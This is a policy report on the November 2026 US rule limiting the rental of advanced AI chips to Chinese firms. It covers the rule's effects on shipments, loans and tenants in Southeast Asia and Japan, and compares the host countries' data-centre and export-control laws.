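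The claim that section 744.23 always covered renting deserves more scepticism than the new rule does. The words "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads them, since buying something for a person is different from delivering it to him. But the 50% figure comes from BIS's November 2026 explanation. It would be harsh to punish a company for crossing a threshold in 2024 that BIS set two years later, especially since BIS was then asking Congress for power over remote access and had not withdrawn its advice that computing services were outside the regulations. The invitation to self-report still puts pressure on companies such as Datasection, which must decide whether to admit to something that may never have been a violation.

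### Selling chips to China while restricting rental

In January 2026, ten months before it restricted renting, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling accelerators to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of about the H200's class from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and stay within a limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X is just under the cut-off at 20,919.

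Under the conditions in the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume sold to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity away from American ones. Independent testers must check the chips before they leave the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

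Critics can fairly ask what the rental limit achieves when the US government is also approving chip sales to China. By May 2026, it had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. If all were H200s, they would have about 14 billion TPP. That is roughly 1,200 times the rental limit, which equals about 758 H200s, and nearly as much as the 1 million H100e that the Institute for Progress estimates China rents abroad this year. The approved chips may not all be delivered, and Beijing may discourage its companies from buying them.

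The two policies, as written, are less contradictory than this suggests. Selling an H200 to a Chinese company requires a licence, and so does renting that company a large cluster of H200s in Japan. BIS reviews both case by case. Before November, it controlled the sale but, as most lawyers understood it, not the rental. The rule lets BIS impose the same kind of conditions on both.

The Blackwell chips that Tencent rents are also above the ceiling for case-by-case review of sales. BIS presumes it will refuse an application to sell a Chinese company one B300, but it reviews case by case an application to rent that company 300 of them in Osaka. The written policy on the most powerful chips is therefore less strict for renting than for buying. This makes some sense, because an owner in Osaka can still cut off its tenant's access.

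BIS's reinterpretation of the older control conflicts with that logic. A Chinese company that uses more than half of a site could face the presumption of refusal, while one that rents the same number of chips in a larger, mixed data centre gets a case-by-case review. The United States has no more control over the chips in the larger site, and the mix of tenants makes the Chinese company's use of them harder to track.

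## What the November 2026 rule did to shipments, finance and plans

Regulatory exposure is the part of a host country's computing capacity, built or planned, that a foreign government's decision can delay, shrink or strand. A data hall is delayed if it opens late because its chips arrive late. A project shrinks if its backers can get licences or loans for only part of it. A data hall is stranded if it has power and cooling but no chips, or no tenant that may lawfully use them.

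The November 2026 rule creates exposure through four channels: undelivered chips, tenants that may have to leave, loans that depend on both, and repairs or upgrades to installed machines. The same megawatt can be exposed through several channels, so adding the four together would overstate a country's total exposure.

### Chips not yet delivered

Within a week of the rule, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers not to deliver orders to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a 26 November Financial Times report cited by The Thaiger. The Financial Times's sources said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*.

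The hold seems to go further than the rule. The rule still lets American companies receive chips in these countries without a licence, but the reports mention no exemption from the hold for their orders. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) predicts disruption for them too. But the reports do not mention Brazil, the fifth country on the list, so Nvidia may have been as worried about Chinese customers in Southeast Asia as about the licence requirement.

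Nvidia's hold on server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries was probably still in force in early December. The Wall Street Journal expected shipments to resume once Nvidia had tightened its checks on partners in the region, according to Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*. On 30 November Nvidia announced such checks, which will require GPU clouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. But an early December Reuters report in The Business Times still described GPU clouds as scrambling for licences.

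Even if Nvidia lifts the hold, Thai, Indonesian, Japanese and Australian owners will need a licence for each new shipment of advanced chips. Nvidia could immediately release only the American companies' orders.

Indonesia has two large projects in this position. The Firmus campus in Batam (360 MW) and the first stage of Indosat's Zankore venture (100 MW) total 460 MW, about four-fifths of the 580 MW the country has now. Both expected chips in the first half of 2027, so a delay of a few months would matter. At Epoch AI's rate of US$12 million per megawatt, the buildings, land and utility works in Batam would cost about US$4.3 billion. If DayOne, which is constructing the buildings, borrowed all of that at 8%, the rate Firmus has discussed for its own bond, each month of delay would cost US$29 million in interest. The interest would be lower if DayOne built the campus in stages.

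A buyer could also lose its place in the queue. If customers elsewhere take the held machines, an Indonesian company that gets its licence in March may have to wait for new ones. Diario TI reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2.7% on news of the hold, while Dell's rose 2.6% and Supermicro's 4.7%. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors apparently didn't expect the server makers to lose much business.

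### Tenants that may have to leave

A licence is now needed for any sizeable Chinese tenant, because 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough to exceed the limit on renting. The best documented case is Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. The Independent Singapore cites two people familiar with the deal who say ByteDance may now abandon it. The likely reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, is that ByteDance wanted Nvidia's most powerful chips, which Aolani may be unable to supply.

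An owner that already has its chips risks losing its tenant before the rent has repaid their price. Two years of rent would repay the price of the Datasection chips in Osaka that Tencent reportedly uses, so Datasection would have recovered only about half if Tencent left after one year. Datasection could look for another customer immediately, because Japan is not on the list of destinations that need a licence, whereas Aolani may have neither chips nor a tenant.

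Much of the rule's effect in Thailand depends on how many contracts operators have already signed. The bank OCBC links 38.4% of approved capacity to China, but most of that capacity is not open yet. Supparat Sivapetchranat Singhara na Ayutthaya, vice-chairman of the Thai data centre association, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that Thailand was relatively lucky because the government had only just begun to allocate power to data centres, so operators could still look for other customers. If allocation had begun six months earlier, he said, contracts with Chinese customers would have made the damage worse, according to udn, a Taiwanese news site.

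This is a fair point about a Thai landlord with an empty site, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese group building a data centre for its own use. Finding new customers for 1,300 MW would also take a long time, even without the licence requirement.

Others in the industry were mostly optimistic about AI in Thailand at a data centre convention in Bangkok on 26 November. But the regional manager of CESE2, a Chinese engineering contractor, said some of his prospective clients had paused their projects. He had also heard that some data centre companies wanted to sell assets, and warned that they might not find buyers without a supply of chips, according to udn. He named no sellers, so the talk of sales is hearsay. He still expects the market to grow in the long run, because Thailand has a large population and is relatively neutral between the United States and China.

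Ken Miyashita of KDDI's Telehouse, by contrast, expects no direct effect. Both managers are probably right about their own businesses. CESE2 depends on Chinese companies that want new halls, while Telehouse sells space and network connections, which many customers use for ordinary servers.

The American rule caused only part of Thailand's slowdown. New applications to the Board of Investment had largely stopped by the summer, and a Thai policy committee paused existing projects in September. A project stalled in late November may have been waiting on both the Thai and American governments.

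### Loans

A bank that lends to a GPU cloud company relies on the tenant's rent for repayment and on the chips as security, and the rule threatens both. The supplier may be unable to ship the chips, the tenant may need a licence that the cloud company can't get, and a bank that seized the chips in Thailand or Indonesia would presumably need another licence to sell them there.

Bankers who had agreed to finance Aolani's project have stopped issuing about US$500 million in credit, according to the two people The Independent Singapore cites. At Epoch AI's rate of US$26 million per megawatt, that would buy servers and networking for about 19 MW, or 8,700 B300s. That cluster would be 39 times the rental limit. If ByteDance used it, Aolani would need a licence wherever it put the chips, including Japan.

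Zankore, which has yet to draw on its loan of up to US$3.1 billion, faces similar questions. Citigroup, ING, Natixis and UOB are asking whether it can legally bring the chips to Indonesia and rent them out remotely, according to The Business Times. They are also weighing the chance that BIS will delay, refuse or later withdraw a licence. If BIS refuses, lenders may lean towards cancelling a loan that is signed but undrawn.

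Banks are also asking whether sites in other countries need a licence. PaleBlueDot, a California GPU cloud company, wants to borrow about US$600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not on the list either, and PaleBlueDot is American, but its lenders still want to know whether it needs a licence. The same question will come up for any Japanese site with a large Chinese tenant.

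The rule can also affect data centre operators that own no chips. Manoj Purush, who manages the law firm Reed Smith's Singapore office, told Reuters that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved power, construction and interest. He expects operators to ask customers to say who will use the computing power, and lenders to ask for a licence before they release money for chips. A small company could then need a licence to get the money, but may find it hard to convince BIS that its project is real until it has the money.

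Older loans carry a separate risk. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered chips used mainly by a Chinese tenant. If a bank financed such a cluster in 2024 on advice that the rental was legal, BIS could now accuse its borrower of a violation. BIS's claim is contestable, but the loan could lose value long before a court rules on it.

Lending has not collapsed, but the amounts at stake are large. Natixis counts US$48 billion of syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. Of that, US$3.6 billion, or 7.5%, came from Chinese and Southeast Asian banks for projects with Chinese owners and tenants. OCBC's figure for Thailand is much higher, at 38.4%, but it is based on capacity rather than loans and includes projects that have not borrowed yet.

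Companies across Asia-Pacific borrowed US$36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, according to the data company Dealogic. Almost all of that period came before the rule, so the figure does not show how lenders have reacted to it. Bankers told Reuters they were being more careful but not retreating.

Nvidia can absorb some of the lenders' risk. It has offered some customers guarantees, support for the resale value of their chips and commitments to rent computing power. These protect lenders if demand is weak, but they can't replace a licence.

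### Repairs and upgrades

Machines already running are the least exposed to the rule, since their owners need no new licence to keep using them for the same customers. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, also expects the rule to have less effect on existing facilities that offer AI services than on new projects.

A replacement sent to Bangkok for a failed accelerator is subject to the same export rules as any other shipment unless an exception covers it. American rules have long had an exception for replacing faulty parts one for one, but an owner would need to check whether it applies to accelerators in the newly listed countries. It would generally not cover replacing a working chip with a better one.

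An owner that can't upgrade falls behind even if nothing breaks. Epoch AI has measured the size of the world's largest single site doubling every seven months. At that pace, if a cluster stayed the same for 21 months, its size relative to the largest site would fall to an eighth of what it was. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers risk falling behind in this way if they don't have a licence by 17 February 2027, because BIS threatens to restrict future exports as a penalty.

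### What governments said and sought

The listed countries mostly responded by seeking continued access to chips. Singapore first said it was studying the details (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). It now plans to negotiate trusted access to advanced chips for its companies, according to The Thaiger. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said companies that want to stay in the market must follow the American rules. Before the rule came out, Malaysia had already said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

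Kirida told CNBC that her government would look closely at data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that sent them on to another country, according to The Thaiger. She warned that new projects that fail to get American approval may be unable to finish construction, and said Thailand would talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming". These checks could help Thai applicants, because BIS takes the host country's controls into account. The Indonesian government was assessing the rule's effect on data centre investment, according to The Business Times.

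Japan's interests are different because companies don't need a licence merely for being located there, so Tokyo doesn't need to negotiate its removal from the list. But Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that Washington could still add Japan to the list, or downgrade its export control status if it tolerated evasion. If Chinese tenants moved from Bangkok or Batam to Osaka through intermediaries, Japan could lose its advantage. The Japanese government also has a reason to press for licences for the country's companies abroad, such as Datasection in Thailand.

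China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security and misusing export controls, and said Beijing would take necessary measures to protect its interests. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry warned of damage to trade rules and semiconductor supply chains, called for consultation and indicated that China could retaliate. Beijing could also increase the risk to the host countries, for example by telling Chinese companies to rent less computing abroad and buy domestic chips.

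### Why an American parent helps

Suppose three companies each want to install 1,000 B300s in Chonburi for Thai customers. Amazon needs no licence under the rule, and its supplier files monthly reports. Siam AI, a Thai GPU cloud, has to apply for a licence and may have to show the licence to a bank before it can borrow. The same is true of a Japanese company. Nvidia's new policy also requires GPU clouds based outside the United States, but not those based in it, to use Fleet Intelligence.

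American clouds lose their advantage when the customers are Chinese, because the limit on renting applies to American companies too. That is why PaleBlueDot's lenders are worried. American clouds could take Thai, Indonesian and Western customers from local rivals, but they can't simply take over the Chinese customers those rivals lose.

Some of that Chinese demand may leave the region. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects the loss of Nvidia servers abroad to push Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai towards Huawei's chips, according to Diario TI. Others could lease data centres in the United States, which the rule still allows. Southeast Asia's market will most likely shrink, at least for a while, with American clouds holding a larger share.

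It is too early to measure such a shift, and several things could limit it. If BIS grants licences quickly, having an American parent will save a subsidiary little more than paperwork. President Trump has also threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. Foreign companies can adapt too. Firmus already has OpenAI and Meta as customers, and if they bought the chips themselves and paid Firmus to run them, the exclusion would apply much more clearly than if Firmus owned them. Thai landlords could also fill their halls with American cloud companies' servers, which would change who owns the chips more than where the data centres are.

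### What could reverse the effects

Guidance from BIS would be the quickest remedy. Tom's Hardware reports that one cloud executive told the Financial Times there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply. BIS could also clarify whether the exclusion for American companies covers a foreign GPU cloud with American tenants. If it does, Zankore may not need a licence for the chips it plans to rent to American financial technology firms, and its lenders would have an answer to their main question.

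Licences would do more for owners with local customers. BIS will review applications case by case, and it already has experience with such licences because about 40 countries needed them before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Its first decisions on Indonesia and Thailand will show lenders what kind of customer list BIS accepts.

BIS could also change the rule after the public has commented, but the rule stays in force in the meantime. The 60 days for comments end on 18 January 2027, the date some lawyers give. Others give 19 January, probably because the 18th is a public holiday in the United States.

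| Date | What happens | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2026 | The allowance for shipments already on their way ends | Buyers with servers in transit |
| Early January 2027 | The present Congress ends, and bills it has not passed lapse | Supporters of tighter chip laws |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments close | Companies and governments that want changes |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for existing suppliers end | Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers |

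BIS has fully reversed a rule before, dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 after companies and allied governments protested. But companies had not yet had to comply with that rule, and the politics have changed. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, said that Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two bills that would add controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

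Nvidia, which had long lobbied against tight controls on sales to China, now says it supports writing the November rule into law and will apply it worldwide. Companies are therefore more likely to get relief through individual licences than through repeal. Those hosting Chinese tenants face the hardest deadline. If BIS has not decided by 17 February, a company such as Datasection will have to choose between suspending its main customer and risking its supply of new chips.

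## What the host governments' own laws require

Indonesia, Thailand and Japan regulate data centres mainly as buildings that take up land and use a lot of power and water. The United States now limits the renting of computing power to foreign companies, but none of these three countries does. A GPU cloud in Bangkok or Osaka that checks its tenants' parent companies does so chiefly because of American rules. Thailand is writing the most detailed rules for the buildings, and Japan has by far the strictest controls on chip exports.

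### Who may own a data centre

A foreign company can own a data centre outright in all three countries. In Thailand this depends on how the telecoms regulator, the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), classifies the business. Data centres need a Type 1 telecommunications licence, the only type with no limit on foreign ownership, according to National Law Review's *Implementation of New Regulatory Regime for Data Centers*. Since 28 August 2026, the commerce ministry has exempted Type 1 businesses from the separate licence that foreigners need for most services. A data centre operator therefore no longer needs promotion by the Board of Investment to avoid that licence, though promotion still brings tax breaks and the right to own land.

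Thailand's telecoms regulator, the NBTC, has proposed moving data centres to the Type 3 licence, which requires majority Thai ownership. Of the 42 data centres that the Board of Investment had promoted by August, 27 have foreign parent companies, so the change could disrupt most of the industry. No other agency had backed the proposal by late September.

Thailand has also made it harder to sell a data centre company. In June 2026 the Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA), which supplies 74 provinces, began requiring the original shareholders of large power users to keep more than 50% of the shares for three years after the company first draws power. The rule covers data centres that connect at 69 kilovolts or above. Mayer Brown warns that it may hinder lenders who hold shares as security. Bangkok and two neighbouring provinces buy from a different utility, which has no such rule. The PEA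 rule applies to shares in the company with the power contract, so it does not restrict changes in who owns the servers.

A 2021 presidential regulation opened Indonesian data centres to full foreign ownership. A foreign-owned company must generally invest more than 10 billion rupiah (about US$600,000), excluding land and buildings, but this minimum is trivial for an AI project.

Japan has no general cap on foreign ownership but screens investors under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a 1949 law that covers both investment and exports. A foreign investor must notify the government before buying into a sensitive sector, and since 2019 those sectors have included information processing, the category for many data centre and cloud businesses. The requirement applies to stakes of 1% or more in a listed company and to even a single share of an unlisted one. Officials normally have 30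 days to review a purchase, can extend that to five months, and can order the investor to change or drop the deal. They rarely issue such orders. The best-known refusal was in 2008, when the government stopped the British fund TCI from raising its stake in the power company J-Power.

Passive investors can claim an exemption from prior notification. Tencent did so in 2021 when it bought about 3.65% of the e-commerce company Rakuten. In 2025 the government withdrew the exemption from investors whose home governments can require them to help gather intelligence, which presumably affects many Chinese companies. But the Act's screening covers purchases of shares and similar investments, so it does not apply to the 5,000 chips that Tencent reportedly rents in Osaka.

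### Permits and Thailand's seven classes

Before 2026 Thailand had no rules specifically for data centres. A developer needed the telecoms licence, a construction permit and a power connection, but no environmental impact assessment unless the site was in an industrial estate that required one. In August the government set up a policy committee under the finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas. Its remit includes power, water and data that matter to national security, according to The Nation's *Cabinet backs data centre board to protect water and power supplies*. The committee proposes standards, but the NBTC and local authorities still issue licences and permits.

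The framework that the cabinet approved on 10 November defines a data centre as a building with equipment for storing, processing or sending data and a total load of at least 0.5 MW. It makes no difference whether the computers serve outside customers or the operator's own business, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand’s Cabinet Approves New Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026). Sites fall into seven classes by total load:

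- Class 1 is anything below 0.5 MW, which the new oversight leaves alone.
- Classes 2 to 4 run from 0.5 MW to just under 20 MW. These sites may stand in commercial zones but must follow codes of practice on noise, heat and water.
- Classes 5 to 7 start at 20 MW. These sites must be in industrial areas and meet stricter grid standards, such as limits on how fast their power use can change.
- Class 7, the top class, starts at 200 MW and has the strictest standards of all.

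Sources differ on whether "industrial areas" means licensed industrial estates, as VietnamPlus' *Thailand tightens regulations on data centres* reports, or any land zoned for industry. This could determine whether a developer can use land it already owns.

The classes are based on total electrical load, including cooling, so they are at best a rough guide to AI computing. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site just under 20 MW has about 14 MW for its computers, enough for some 6,500 of Nvidia's B300s. That is 29 times the number at which the American limit on renting applies, and the site could still stand in a commercial district. The lowest class threshold happens to be close to the American one. A site just under 0.5 MW would hold about 160 B300s, fewer than the 223 needed to exceed the American limit, though it could hold enough Rubins to exceed it.

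The requirements for a project depend on its status on 14 August 2026, when the regulation that created the committee took effect. Sites that already had a construction permit or investment promotion may proceed under existing law. Those with a permit have a year to meet the new environmental and economic requirements, while those with investment promotion have a year to meet the environmental ones. New projects, and expansions that add 20 MW or more, must meet all the new requirements and go through a single screening office. The screening committee can require developers to pitch for approval.

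Most of this is still policy, and agencies expect to need about a year to write it into binding rules. Changing the town plans alone should take eight to 12 months. The first approvals under the framework could come in December 2026, and the September pause on 166 projects has no formal end date. A separate bill on digital infrastructure, which reached the House of Representatives in July and is still at an early stage, would go further. Every data centre would need a licence from the digital economy minister, and existing ones would have 180 days to apply once the licensing rules took effect. Operators would also have to keep Thai personal, corporate and government data in the country, with limited exceptions.

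### Conditions on Thai investment privileges

The Board of Investment can impose conditions sooner, because companies that want its tax breaks have to accept them. Besides the staffing quota, it requires companies to complete work such as training, joint courses with universities or support for Thai suppliers before they claim the exemption from corporate income tax, according to The Nation. The board also sets standards for energy and water use.

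Applicants must now first pass the energy minister's screening panel. In March 2026 the board asked only for a letter from the energy regulator confirming that there was enough electricity. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the panel replaced the letter before anyone had published the panel's procedures or criteria. The board's secretary-general has since said that every project must bring a concrete benefit to Thailand, and gave sharing computing capacity as one example. That is the only condition in the Thai rules that comes close to regulating the chips themselves. If the board writes capacity sharing into promotion certificates, Thai researchers could get time on foreign-owned accelerators.

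Large data centre investors must also lodge a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht (about US$135,000) for each megawatt they reserve, according to The Nation's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows*. They get half back when they use 50% of the proposed power, and the rest at 70%. The rule is meant to stop developers from hoarding power allocations and reselling them. More than 110 applicants had asked for over 30,000 MW, and Ekniti thought that at most a quarter of them had real plans, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets noise, water use limits for data centres*. Guarantees for all that power would total about 135 billion baht (US$4 billion), so the rule should drive out many speculators.

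### Permits in Indonesia and Japan

In Indonesia a data centre company registers through a national online system that issues licences according to the risk of the activity. It also needs environmental and building approvals. At Nongsa Digital Park in Batam, the administrator of the special economic zone handles much of this on site. Under 2020 finance ministry rules, a project in such a zone worth at least 1 trillion rupiah (about US$60 million) can be exempt from corporate income tax for 20 years. Kabil, where DayOne has its second campus, is outside the special zone, but all of Batam is a free trade zone, which goods enter without import duty or value added tax. These benefits depend on the size and type of the investment, so an operator keeps them whichever customers it rents to.

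Japan has no special licence for data centres. An operator needs building approval, must follow fire rules on the fuel for its generators and may have to register or file a notification as a telecoms business. Companies that use the energy equivalent of 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year must also report their consumption under the energy conservation law. A data centre reaches that level at an average load of less than 1 MW, so the government receives energy reports on nearly every sizeable AI site. The reports cover power use and efficiency and contain little information about who uses the site.

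### Taking chips out of the country

Japan controls exports of chips through the same Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. An exporter needs a licence from the industry ministry, METI, for goods on a control list, which includes computers and electronic components above set performance levels. METI has added semiconductor items to the list several times since 2023. Many unlisted goods also need a licence under a "catch-all" control if the exporter knows, or METI has told it, that they may be for weapons. The law applies regardless of who made the goods, so an Nvidia server leaving Osaka for Shanghai can need a Japanese licence as well as an American one. Unlike the American rules, it doesn't cover a sale from one company in Japan to another. The most serious offences carry up to 10 years in prison and fines of up to 1 billion yen (US$6.3 million) for companies.

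Japanese police enforce the Act, with mixed results. In 2020 they arrested three executives of the machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki over spray dryers sent to China. The dispute was over whether the machines met the technical definition on the list. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021, and in 2025 the Tokyo High Court found the investigation unlawful. No case involving AI accelerators is publicly known.

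Thailand has a law that could control such exports, but it doesn't yet apply to AI chips in practice. The Trade Controls of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2019 has two kinds of control. One is a catch-all rule, in force since December 2021, which bans a shipment if the Department of Foreign Trade finds a risk that it will contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The department acts only when it has information about such a risk, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Regulation on DUI Control Measure* (2021). Accelerators bound for a Chinese chatbot company would be unlikely to meet that test. The basic penalty is up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 200,000 baht (US$6,000), or both. The fine alone would be a weak deterrent, since Indosat paid about US$3 million for each of its GB200 racks.

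The second way is licensing. Thailand has listed 1,775 dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, in 10 categories. The list includes 237 items under electronics and 21 under computers, according to To Van (2025), in *Thailand To Implement New Export Licensing Rules For Dual-Use Items*. Thailand planned to start with nuclear items in early 2026 and cover every category by the middle of the year. Licensing began on 30 July, and the first phase covers only nuclear items, according to The Nation's *Thailand to tighten dual-use export rules to block WMD-related misuse*. The next phase is for navigation, aviation and maritime technology, along with some electronic systems. Officials would only study whether to control goods passing through Thailand to other countries, according to The Nation's *Commerce ministry launches ‘licensing’ scheme to control dual-use exports*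 (2025).

Thailand's control list follows the European Union's, which added advanced computing chips only in its 2025 update. If Thailand uses an older edition, it could miss some accelerators even once its export controls cover electronics and computers. Officials who rehearsed the nuclear phase with more than 40 customs posts in July acknowledged that controlling dual-use exports was new for everyone involved, according to MGR Online's *พาณิชย์”ซักซ้อมใช้มาตรการคุมสินค้า DUI หมวด 0 (นิวเคลียร์)* (2026).

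Thailand has therefore promised more than its laws let it enforce. After unconfirmed reports that companies in Thailand were sending Nvidia chips on to China, the Board of Investment and the Customs Department agreed to work towards checking all imports and exports of electronics, according to The Nation's *Thailand Crackdown*. The board can revoke the tax breaks of a company that misstates where its exports come from, but this threatens only companies that have tax breaks. In The Thaiger's report, the vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, didn't name the law behind her November promise to check chip importers. For now, the government would probably have to rely on ordinary customs law, which punishes false declarations but not honestly declared shipments of GPUs.

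The commerce ministry also played down the problem, saying the new American restrictions covered about 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports, according to CNA's *Thailand to seek US tariff cut after reaching key terms*. The share is low partly because Thai electronics factories import huge numbers of ordinary chips. As in Indonesia, the trade figures may also miss accelerators inside servers.

Indonesia appears to have no general law on dual-use exports. Separate laws cover nuclear material and chemical weapons. The Trade Law of 2014 lets the government restrict exports to protect national security, but no ministry is known to have used that power on accelerators. A company that brought servers into Batam legally and shipped them to China with accurate papers might break American law without breaking Indonesian law. If Indonesian police pursue Megaspeed's local arm, they may have to look for a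 customs or document offence.

Indonesia has made broader promises to the United States. The two countries signed a trade agreement on 19 February 2026, according to The Nation's *‘ASEAN’ races to seal U.S. tariff deals; Thailand lags ‘Indonesia-Vietnam’* (2026). A July 2025 joint statement had set out the agreement's framework. In it, Indonesia agreed to cooperate on export controls and investment security, and to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection, which makes it easier for companies to send Indonesians' personal data there. The statement did not mention AI chips. Indonesia was on the American licensing list nine months after the signing, despite its promise to cooperate.

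### Identifying the tenants

None of the three countries requires data centres to report their tenants routinely. Thailand is building the system that could most easily collect this information. The digital economy ministry will run a dashboard called TH-DC, where agencies will record each project's status, permits, and demand for power and water. The ministry is also drafting a law that would require operators to report their operations through the dashboard, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The planned data do not include tenants, but the ministry could add them through this law with little effort. Sasikarn Wattanachan, a spokesperson for the United Thai Nation Party, wants companies to disclose where their money comes from and whom the technology will serve, according to The Thaiger's *Weak AI and data centre rules could expose Thai data*.

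Thai companies check their customers because their American suppliers require it. According to HeadTopics, the distributor SIS says checking an end user's background and nationality can take up to 90 days. The companies keep the results, which also go to the US government when a licence is involved.

In Indonesia, a 2019 government regulation and a 2020 ministerial regulation require private "electronic system operators" that serve Indonesians to register with the communications ministry and give officials access to data for supervision and criminal investigations. Police can ask for subscriber information, and operators generally have five days to provide it. A cloud company would therefore probably have to name a customer under investigation. It is less clear whether a landlord such as DayOne counts as the operator of its tenants' systems, or whether a cloud company with only foreign customers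 has to register.

The ministry has used these powers mainly on consumer services. In July 2022 it temporarily blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam for failing to register, and in January 2026 it blocked the chatbot Grok over sexualised images. No action against a GPU cloud or data centre landlord is publicly known. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 adds duties for anyone who handles personal data, with fines of up to 2% of annual revenue. But a Chinese company could train a model in Batam without using any Indonesian's data. The agency that was to enforce the law did not exist when the law's two-year transition period ended in October 2024.

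Japan's law on money laundering requires banks, finance leasing companies and several other trades to verify their customers' identity, but not cloud companies. METI learns most about the clusters that it subsidises under the Economic Security Promotion Act. To qualify, a company must submit a plan for supplying cloud computing. The minister approves the plan only if the company is likely to maintain supply for a minimum number of years and has said what it will do in a shortage. The company must report on the plan every year, and the minister can withdraw approval if the company doesn't follow it.

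These conditions are meant to secure computing for Japan and do not create a register of users, but they would make it hard for Sakura Internet or SoftBank to justify handing most of a subsidised cluster to a foreign tenant. Datasection was not among the companies that received the 2024 awards, so the conditions probably do not apply to it, although it is the Japanese case where they would matter most.

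Another part of the Act, in force since May 2024, applies to designated companies in essential services such as power, telecoms and banking. They must notify the government before installing important equipment and give details of the suppliers. Officials could use this requirement to examine a bank's cloud provider, but it would not cover a foreign company's AI cluster in the same building.

### What the tenants train

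None of the three countries requires a company to tell the government that it is training an AI model, however large. Only Japan has a general AI statute in force. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, and businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give guidance and advice. The Act has no fines, no licences and no computing threshold above which developers must report. METI will know a good deal about what Noetra trains, but only because it funds the work and reviews it every year.

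Thailand's draft AI law had passed public consultation by September 2026 but is not yet in force. Thailand's digital infrastructure bill would license data centres and regulate cloud services. Its main requirements for data centres concern where they keep data, whom they employ and how they get power and water. Indonesia issued a non-binding circular on AI ethics in 2023 and drew up a national AI roadmap in 2025.

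### The answers compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Question | Indonesia | Thailand | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may own a data centre? | Foreign companies may own all of it | Foreign companies may own all of it; the NBTC has proposed a Thai majority | Foreign companies may own all of it, subject to screening |
| What permits does it need? | Business, environmental and building approvals, partly through the zone administrator in Nongsa | Telecoms licence and construction permit; new screening from 0.5 MW and industrial siting from 20 MW, not yet fully in law | No special licence; building, fire and energy rules |
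| Is the re-export of chips controlled? | No general control; a promise to cooperate with the United States | The law exists, but licensing covers only nuclear items so far | Yes, for listed goods and suspected weapons use; no known case on AI chips |
| Must operators identify or report tenants? | No routine report; officials can demand customer data, but no known case involves a GPU cloud | No; a law on notifying operations is in draft | No; subsidised clouds report yearly on their supply plans |
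| Must anyone declare what models they train? | No | No; an AI law is in draft | No; the AI Promotion Act relies on cooperation |

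## Whether physical location gives a government oversight

Many governments treat a data centre on home soil as one they control. India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan both present domestic data centres as a protection for sovereignty, according to Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* The reasoning behind this view has four steps:

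1. A large cluster of accelerators is easy to find.
2. The state where it stands has legal power over it.
3. That state can learn who uses the cluster and for what.
4. It can stop a use it objects to.

The idea that chips are a good means of governing AI owes much to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They argue that AI chips are detectable, because a large cluster needs a big building and a lot of power. The chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can call back a published dataset or algorithm. They are quantifiable too, because officials can count them and measure their speed. The researchers add that very few companies make these chips.

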